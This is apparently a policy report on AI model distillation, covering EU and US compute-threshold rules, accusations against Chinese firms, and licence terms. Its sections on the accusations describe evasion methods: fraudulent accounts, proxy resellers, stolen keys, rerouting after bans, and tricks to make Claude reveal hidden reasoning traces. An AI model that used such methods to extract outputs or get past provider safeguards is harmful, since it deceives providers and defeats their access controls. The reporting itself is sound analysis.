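DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to about $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Both totals are around a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1 also went through reinforcement learning, but that stage would have needed twice the compute of V3's pretraining to bring R1 to $10^{25}$ FLOP.

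The lower figure for V3 is the right one because the Commission's general rule is to count the operations the developer actually performed. The Commission offers the formula $6PD$ only for some "dense" models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Putting V3's total of 671 billion parameters into that formula would give $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is over the European threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true value, and neither model is close enough to the threshold for an error of that size to matter.

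It is harder to tell which thresholds Kimi K3 passes. If K3, like K2, uses roughly 3% of its parameters for each token, it has nearly 90 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion and would pass the European threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 19 trillion training tokens. It probably does pass, since some developers train far smaller models on 36 trillion tokens, judging by the Commission's worked examples. K3 would need about 190 trillion tokens to pass $10^{26}$ FLOP, which seems unlikely. Its total compute depends mainly on its size and pretraining, and whatever Moonshot took from Claude adds very little.

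### What the European Commission counts

The general rule in the Commission's guidelines is that a provider should count all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. Three paragraphs then deal with the parts of a distillation project:

- Under paragraph 120, the provider counts the computation used to write synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including data it later discarded. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts all 100.
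- Under paragraph 121, it counts the training behind any parameters the model inherited, for example because the developer started from an existing model.
- Under paragraph 122, it may leave out the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, and also the training of "parent model(s) used in distillation".

For DeepSeek's student, the count would therefore be Alibaba's $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP plus the $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ for distillation, excluding V3's pretraining. Including V3's $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ would raise the total to about $6.8 \times 10^{24}$, but the student would cross no additional threshold. The exclusion matters a lot when the teacher is larger. The licensed model in the example of Companies A and B took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train, so if the teacher's training counted, every student of that model would exceed every threshold now in force.

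The Commission says it leaves out public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. It gives no reason for leaving out parent models. One plausible reason is that a distiller cannot find out how much computation a closed teacher model used. Another is that the web now contains so much chatbot output that a strict rule might count nearly every new model as a descendant of several very large ones.

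The treatment of public data lets a distiller exclude the computation used to generate the teacher's output by publishing the samples, but this would lower its count by only a small fraction of a percent. The guidelines are unclear about a teacher that grades the student's attempts. Paragraph 122 excludes the computation used to *train* auxiliary models such as reward models, but running a grader contributes to the student's capabilities, so the general rule would seem to include it.

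The position may be different when a company distils its own model. Paragraph 23 mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pretraining run, and counts everything the provider does downstream of that run as the same model. If a company shrinks its flagship model and retrains the smaller version to imitate the original, the result is plausibly still the flagship for legal purposes, with all the same duties. If the smaller model has its own pretraining run, paragraph 122 seems the better fit. A rival that distils the flagship through an API benefits from paragraph 122 in any case.

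### Conflicting summaries, and possible revisions

The law firm DLA Piper wrote that when a model trained above $10^{23}$ FLOP is distilled or quantised, the original model's computation must be taken into account. This is right for quantised versions, because quantisation only stores the same parameters less precisely, and paragraph 121 covers inherited parameters. But it contradicts paragraph 122 for models distilled by another company, so a developer of such a model that relied on the summary would overestimate its duties.

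The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Recital 111 of the act counts "synthetic data generation" towards cumulative computation, which supports paragraph 120, but it does not mention training parent models. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so for now they are the best guide to what a distiller would face.

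The Commission may also revise its guidelines on general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives April and July 2026 dates for them, but these are probably mistakes rather than signs of a new edition. The July date is exactly a year after the original, and the rules the firm describes match the 2025 text. The EU amended the AI Act itself in 2026, but none of the changes Mayer Brown lists affects the $10^{25}$ threshold or how developers count compute towards it.

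### Distilling into a downloaded model

Company B in the earlier example trained its own model, but many distillers download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, as DeepSeek did with Qwen. The European rules require less of distillers who do this.

The Commission treats a modifier as a model's provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. For the Qwen model, a third is about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is about 1,500 times the $7.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP used to fine-tune the student. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it may instead use a threshold of a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for a model without systemic risk, which is still over 40 times what the fine-tuning used.

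The *s1* experiment is a more extreme case. It used 16 chips for 26 minutes. If they were Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, they performed about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the amount that would make Muennighoff and colleagues providers of the new model.

The Commission chose a relative test to treat large and small models alike, since the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. It also expected few modifications to meet the threshold at first. It reasoned that a modification on this scale will probably change a model significantly. That is sensible, but modifications that use less computation can also change a model significantly, and distillation is the clearest example. DLA Piper describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities while using far less than a third of the original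 computation. The firm concludes that a "significant change" could come well before the one-third mark, which fits the guidelines, since they describe one third as only indicative. But the Commission tells developers on its website that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass one third, so a distiller below that mark could reasonably expect not to be treated as a provider.

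Systemic-risk status carries over to some modified models. If a company modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the computation that trained it, the Commission presumes that the result also has high-impact capabilities. This presumption applies only to models built from the original's parameters, so it doesn't cover a model trained on the original's outputs, however closely the two match.

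### Designation by capability

The AI Act's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act tests by whether the model matches the most advanced ones. Under the Act's text, a small distilled model that met this test would come under the extra duties immediately, even if it was below the threshold.

The distilled model's developer would not have to notify the Commission, however. According to a footnote in the guidelines, that duty currently applies only when a model meets the compute threshold or is a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Until it does, it has to find capable models below the threshold by itself.

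The Commission can then designate them, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The developer's duties begin when it learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can have a model recalled from the market. It can also demand information and run its own evaluations. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

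Designation is the strongest tool in current law against a capable student model with a low compute count. It applies to foreign developers that put a model on the EU market, which includes uploading its parameters for Europeans to download. An open-source licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk. But designation is a poor substitute for a decision before training, because the Commission would usually need a finished model to test, and a recall cannot retrieve copies of published parameters.

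A less obvious problem is that the Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level of capability, and expects the level to rise as the best models improve. Suppose a teacher becomes able to help with a serious cyberattack, and a student acquires the same ability eight months later. By then the most advanced models may be well ahead of both, so the student might fall short of the standard even though it would be as dangerous as the teacher was when regulators first worried about it. The act also allows designation for equivalent *impact*, which might cover a student with many users but would not obviously cover one with only a few, even if they use it for something harmful.

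### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate bill of March 2025 tried to address distilled models directly. It defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or any model produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, with no minimum cost. Read literally, the second definition covered a small model that a hobbyist had fine-tuned on a frontier model's answers for a few hundred dollars, although the bill's main duties fell only on large developers.

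Legislators then added a minimum cost to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The version they passed covered a distilled model only if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

The clause would have caught much less than it seemed to. It measured the cost of the "final training run" at average American cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, the fine-tuning in the worked example would cost about $1,100. If the final run also included the student's pretraining, the cost would be about $4.9 million, still slightly under the minimum. So even with a teacher above $10^{26}$ operations, a student of this size would probably have fallen outside the clause on either reading.

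The definition of distillation left other gaps. It covered only "supervised learning", which includes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers but probably not reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader. The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have similar or equivalent capabilities, so a developer could argue that a student with only some of the teacher's abilities did not qualify. The teacher also had to qualify as a frontier model based on its own computation, so a model distilled from a distilled model was not covered.

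The act would have required safety protocols only from large developers, defined as those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Opponents nevertheless thought it went too far. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned of a "knowledge distillation trap", in which a startup with $30 million in capital would have to write full safety protocols after spending $5 million on distillation. In fact, the startup would have needed about 20 such projects before it owed any protocol. In practice the distillation clause would mainly have extended large developers' duties to the smaller models they distilled. It would have done little about an unlicensed company whose main expense was access to another company's API.

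Hochul had signed the act on condition that legislators amend it in 2026. On 27 March she signed the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the whole article with one that has no distillation clause. None of the bill's ten findings mentions distillation. Cooley notes that the new definition of a frontier model comes almost word for word from California's law, so the clause was probably dropped to match California, not because anyone had decided distilled models were harmless.

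### California and the federal bills

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), it has the same scope as the amended New York act, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's. Both acts apply only to broadly trained, general-purpose models. Compute from the original training run counts towards their threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, as does compute from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

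A company that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model would therefore seem to have to count the original model's computation, with no one-third test. A company that fine-tuned a small model on a frontier model's answers would count only the computation used to train the small model and its own fine-tuning. Neither state mentions the computation used to generate the answers, which the Commission includes, but counting it would change the total in the worked example by less than 0.01%.

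Even if a student model's training exceeded $10^{26}$ operations, its developer might escape the heavier duties. In both states these apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents. A revenue test suits distillers less well than companies that sell frontier models, because distillation appeals largely to companies that cannot afford to match the leaders' spending.

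In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its definition of a frontier model, like the states', starts above $10^{26}$ operations. The definition does not mention distillation, but the draft lists "model extraction" among the threats for which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop voluntary security standards. The draft therefore treats distillation as something a teacher model's owner should guard against, and gives the resulting student model no special status.

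Obernolte's later bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, keeps the same threshold. It narrows the requirement to publish a safety framework to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. It provides licences for the independent organisations that would check developers' safety work, but not for models or training runs.

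The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official review its thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Such advances, like distillation, let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold. However, the official could only raise the compute threshold. The European Commission can adjust its own threshold in either direction and add tests of capability.

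## Which firms have been accused of distilling rivals' models, and on what evidence?

Since January 2025, American companies and government agencies have accused at least eight Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, SenseTime, StepFun, Xiaomi and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. There is fairly strong published evidence that several of these companies collected answers from American models on a large scale. The evidence of what they did with the answers is much weaker, and some specific claims don't fit the release dates of the models involved.

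### DeepSeek and R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within days OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, said they were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained it on the output of OpenAI's models. Neither company published logs or samples. According to Gizmodo, the allegation was that DeepSeek had learned from another model's outputs, including its reasoning steps. However, OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning traces, so an ordinary customer could have collected o1's answers but not those traces.

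In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee presented the accusation as fact. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had influenced the committee's work, so the finding is not independent support for OpenAI's complaint. A year later, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, repeated the finding in testimony to the same committee and said that independent reporting had corroborated it.

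DeepSeek did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the House report, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). Its R1 paper comes closest to a response, with an experiment on a model that predated o1. The experiment addresses accidental contamination from web text, but not the charge that employees deliberately collected OpenAI's output.

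OpenAI made this charge more specific in February 2026, when it told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models", as quoted by Just Security. In the same month, according to Lawfare, Google described a distillation attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Both disclosures were much less substantial than Anthropic's.

### What Anthropic counted

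On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, the metadata attached to requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. The three campaigns differed a good deal:

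- DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges, mostly about reasoning and grading. Its accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers.
- Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million, covering coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.
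- MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, aimed at coding agents and the use of software tools. Anthropic compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans and watched the campaign while it was still running.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch is consistent with distillation, but a company that only wanted the best coding assistant would also have upgraded.

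Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter of 10 June to two senators, alleging that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as Euronext reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave larger figures and named four companies that had not been in the February disclosure.

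| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and turned the result into training data |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with requests from users of certain coding tools |
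| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Used Claude to clean reasoning traces, judge answers and write tasks |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own customers' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | no figure | | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | no figure | | Ran a reseller of American models through a shell company |

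The two Alibaba figures overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added together. The figure in the June letter averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the one in the September report averages about 1.6 million. Either Alibaba sped up after early June or Anthropic later connected more traffic to it.

These counts also measure different things. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently sent some customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in ten days, through 5,380 accounts. Relaying a request serves a customer even if nobody trains on the answer, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean traces it had already collected, so several exchanges could have gone into one training example.

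Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax, 150 to 400 billion tokens from about 16 million exchanges, implies 9,000 to 24,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba would have collected about 1.4 to 3.7 trillion tokens, roughly 70 to 180 times what Lambert's team used to fine-tune Olmo 3. It seems unlikely that Alibaba fine-tuned anything on that much text. More likely, its exchanges were shorter or it discarded most of them. Some exchanges may have been ordinary engineering work, since Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure and doesn't give a breakdown.

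### Signs of what the data was for

Some of the behaviour is hard to explain as anything but distillation, because ordinary customers have little use for thousands of hidden reasoning traces, which are obviously useful for training a reasoning model. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning, which Anthropic calls a thinking signature, instead of the reasoning itself. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into full traces. Another company, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for exposing Claude's reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

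Anthropic also says that Alibaba distilled Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Query logs alone could not establish that. The timing raises further doubts about Qwen 3.5, because Alibaba released the first of these models in February 2026, months before the traffic that Anthropic counted. Alibaba might have used earlier traffic, or distilled Claude only into later Qwen 3.5 models.

Anthropic may have better evidence than query counts, though. It says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor the training runs. If so, Anthropic's logs could contain the training code and perhaps the progress of the runs, which would be close to direct evidence of training. Anthropic has described such activity publicly but has not published the code, so outsiders cannot check what the logs contain.

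Anthropic also says its own research shows that fewer exchanges than these companies collected can bring significant gains. This makes the alleged benefit plausible, but the research doesn't measure the benefit to any particular Chinese model.

### How the requests reached American models

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Developers there reach it through proxy resellers, which Chinese users call transfer stations. These resellers open many accounts using false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use stolen API keys. The reseller forwards a customer's request from one of these accounts and passes back the answer, so Anthropic sees the reseller's account but not the customer.

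When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller switches to another. A single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from distillers with unrelated ones. The American security agencies also describe developers going through cloud platforms and through aggregators that remove information about the user. According to CyberInsider, some had systems that automatically rerouted requests when a provider blocked a route. Developers saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams.

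Resellers make attribution harder because so many people use them. One pool of accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A Chinese operator of fake dating apps, whom Anthropic describes elsewhere in its September report, also used resellers. SCSP points out that using a relay does not prove that every customer behind it is distilling. An accuser therefore needs evidence from the requests themselves, such as repeated prompts or metadata that identifies an employee.

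Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges with Claude without permission and sell them as training data, which is how SenseTime allegedly obtained its transcripts. A company that buys these exchanges doesn't have to query Claude itself, so the provider might see no traffic from that company even if its model had learned a lot from Claude.

The evidence about MiniMax's shell company is more ambiguous. The company sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and does not disclose who owns it. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect exchanges for training. That may well be right, but a reseller that wanted only to make money would also choose American models over Chinese ones, which Chinese customers can buy without its help.

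### The advisory of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory of 8 September. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, allegedly used Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4 model's coding ability.

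The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others allegedly used, but don't explain how they know. The lists can at least be checked against release dates, because a model cannot be trained on the outputs of one that did not yet exist. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, then updated both.

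| Alleged source | Released | Earliest version of V3 or R1 it could plausibly have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
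| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI models. The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini, from 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. So at most three of the 12 models existed when DeepSeek released the original R1.

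The last version of R1 came out in May 2025, before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released, so neither could have helped train any version of it. They could have helped train late versions of V3, but only if the campaign continued well past mid-2025. MiniMax's entry has a similar flaw. The agencies say the company used Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, to improve its M2 model, which had already come out in October. The dates would fit a later update, M2.1.

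The agencies most likely combined everything each company had used over a long period and attached the list to its best-known models. These mistakes are no reason to think DeepSeek was innocent, but they make the list poor evidence about the version of R1 that caused the alarm in January 2025. The only listed models that could have been sources for that version are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini. None of them produces the long reasoning traces that made R1 notable, and the list omits o1, the obvious suspect.

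### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

A narrower dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July 2026. Axios reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had in April accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract American models' capabilities. In July he accused Moonshot specifically of drawing on Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 and of building an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. The September advisory repeats the claim about Fable.

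According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. But 1 July was when Fable 5 returned. It had also been available before the US government restricted it on 12 June, a date inferred from eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Moonshot could therefore have collected answers in two separate periods, which were too short to train K3 from the beginning but perhaps long enough to affect the last stages of fine-tuning.

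Anthropic's own account is more damaging to the accusation. Anthropic says that only one of the cases in its September report, which covers activity through August, involved Fable, and that case was Zhipu's. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities, found the safeguards too strong and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic names Opus models in Moonshot's case. The agencies could have information from elsewhere, such as a reseller or an intelligence source. But Shen (2026) reported in July, in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claim, and neither the agencies nor Anthropic has since published any that ties Fable to K3. The evidence that Moonshot used Claude extensively is much stronger.

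### What outsiders can check

A company's traffic logs are the best available evidence that somebody collected its model's answers, but only the company can inspect them. SCSP describes the counts based on them as unverified allegations by the provider. Anthropic also has a stake in how people interpret its logs, because it competes with the accused companies and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, which it already supported. But OpenAI's separate complaint about DeepSeek makes it less likely that Anthropic entirely misread its traffic.

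A government may base a claim on better information than any company has, but readers can check the claim only where it includes specific details, such as a date.

Anyone can check for resemblance between models when the suspected student is an open-weight model. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which is suggestive, but the phrase could have come from queries to Claude, purchased transcripts, web pages or another model that had learned it. More formal statistical tests compare whole patterns of output instead of single phrases.

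The easiest evidence to check is in papers where researchers name the model whose outputs they trained on. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents for an article republished as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described generating training material with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, refining and scoring it, and training smaller Qwen models on the result. An earlier Reuters review, republished as AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), covered more than 80 papers and patents and found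 military researchers using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the same way.

In these papers, researchers at Alibaba and elsewhere acknowledge distilling American models. But the projects were modest and openly reported, and the papers don't confirm that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts or trained its flagship models on 151 million exchanges with Claude.

### The replies, and American distillers

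The accused companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to reports of the June letter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately comment on the September advisory either, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Their silence is weak evidence, because a company that might face American sanctions has reasons to keep quiet whether or not the accusation is true.

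The Chinese government has answered on behalf of the accused Chinese firms. Its first direct reply to the accusations about K3, the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) of 27 July, dismissed them as lacking "any actual evidence" and pointed to the very short interval between the release of American and Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times, reported that after the September advisory the ministry both denied the claims as groundless and defended distillation as a common, neutral practice, and threatened countermeasures.

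Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July. They told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique but that they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft. A US official who described the exchange to Reuters said the Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

The ministry also alleges that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, though it names none. At least one clearly has. Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, released on 15 July, according to Fortune (2026). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, but building on a model's downloaded parameters would not count as distillation. Zyphra openly distils other companies' models. American researchers trained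 Vicuna and *s1* on output from ChatGPT and Gemini.

The technique is common in both countries, as the ministry says. But Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use Kimi, because Moonshot publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. The complaint against the Chinese companies is mainly that they used deception and broke terms of service.

Many commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic even on that point. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books for training. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against any of the three companies when it made its February accusations.

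## Do terms of use and model licences forbid distillation, and can they be enforced?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. Licences for open-weight models range from banning distillation outright to explicitly permitting it. No AI company appears to have sued a distiller for breaking its terms of use or model licence, so how far courts would enforce them is partly guesswork. American courts would probably enforce terms against opening false accounts and evading bans more readily than terms against training on a model's answers.

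### What the providers' terms forbid

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid consumers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement has almost the same ban, with two exceptions. Customers may use output to train models that classify or organise data, if they keep those models to themselves, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid service. The agreement also bans reverse engineering, which it defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, still refer customers to their main agreements and add no rule on distillation.

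Anthropic's 2025 terms bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", or from helping anyone else to do so. *License to Distill*, a 2026 legal analysis by Variant, an investment firm with a declared interest in the subject, reports both restrictions. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) quotes a February 2025 version of Google's Gemini API terms, which forbids using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services".

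Anthropic's ban is broader than OpenAI's or Google's because it covers any competing product, even one whose maker trained no model. OpenAI's ban applies to the output, whatever the customer's reason for collecting it, while Anthropic's and Google's apply to use of the service. A customer that saved Claude's answers during ordinary work, and only later thought of training a model on them, could argue that it never used the service for a forbidden purpose. That argument might fail, and it would be harder to make under OpenAI's wording.

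The quoted clauses also leave open what counts as competing. A small model that summarises hospital notes might not have competed with OpenAI in 2023, but it might now that OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare. Microsoft's 2024 terms for Copilot avoided this problem by forbidding customers to use it to create or improve any other AI service.

All these clauses restrict what a customer does. They attach no conditions to the student model, so someone who later downloads it has no obligation under them to the teacher's provider.

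### What open-weight licences require of a student

Some model licences attach conditions to the student model. The main examples are Meta's later Llama licences, Google's earlier terms for its Gemma models, and OpenRAIL, a family of "responsible AI" licences that researchers introduced in 2022.

| Licence | Training another model on outputs | Conditions on the student |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (MIT licence, 2025) | allowed | none |
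| Llama 2 (2023) | forbidden for other large language models | |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | allowed | if published, its name must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma terms (2024) | allowed | distributors must pass on Google's use restrictions |
| OpenRAIL-M (2022) | allowed | distributors must pass on the licence's use restrictions |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | forbidden for foundational generative models | |

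DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence, and added a statement that users may distil R1 to train other models. Developers treat the Llama licence's naming rule loosely. The rule requires the name of a fine-tuned Llama model to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek called one of its distilled Llama models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Meta seems to have taken no action.

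The Llama rule covers a student model trained on Llama's outputs as well as a model built from Llama's parameters. It probably doesn't cover a third developer's model trained on the student's outputs, because those outputs aren't Llama's, unless a court treats the student as part of the original Llama materials.

The Gemma terms and OpenRAIL licences go further by defining a derivative to include a model made by transferring patterns from the original's outputs, and both mention distillation and synthetic data by name. Anyone who distributes such a derivative must impose the original's list of forbidden uses on the next recipient, so in principle the list can apply to several generations of models. But the definition covers only a model whose developer meant it to perform similarly to the original. A developer that mixed a few thousand Gemma answers into a much larger dataset could deny that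 aim. There is also some tension in Google's terms, which claimed no rights in Gemma's outputs but treated models trained on them as derivatives.

The only licence terms that carry over to derived models are bans on certain uses, such as giving medical advice. Neither licence requires the student model's developer to test the model for dangerous abilities or tell anyone that it exists.

Developers have been abandoning these clauses. Meta lifted Llama 2's ban in July 2024. DeepSeek released the original V3 under a custom licence modelled on OpenRAIL, then switched to the MIT licence in 2025. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence with no rule about distilled models. According to Variant, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that offer models as a service and have over $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate deal with Moonshot,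 and the largest products must display K3's name. Neither condition is aimed at training on K3's answers.

### Following a dataset out of the contract

American courts usually enforce terms that a customer accepted by clicking a button, as Anthropic requires when somebody opens an account. They are less consistent when a page only mentions the terms near a sign-in button, and they generally refuse to enforce terms that a visitor would have to search for. A distiller that opens thousands of accounts has probably agreed to the terms each time.

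The larger difficulty is that a contract binds only the parties to it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a customer collects the 800,000 answers from Company A's model and posts them online. Company B downloads the answers and trains a model on them. B has never dealt with A, so A has no contract to enforce against B.

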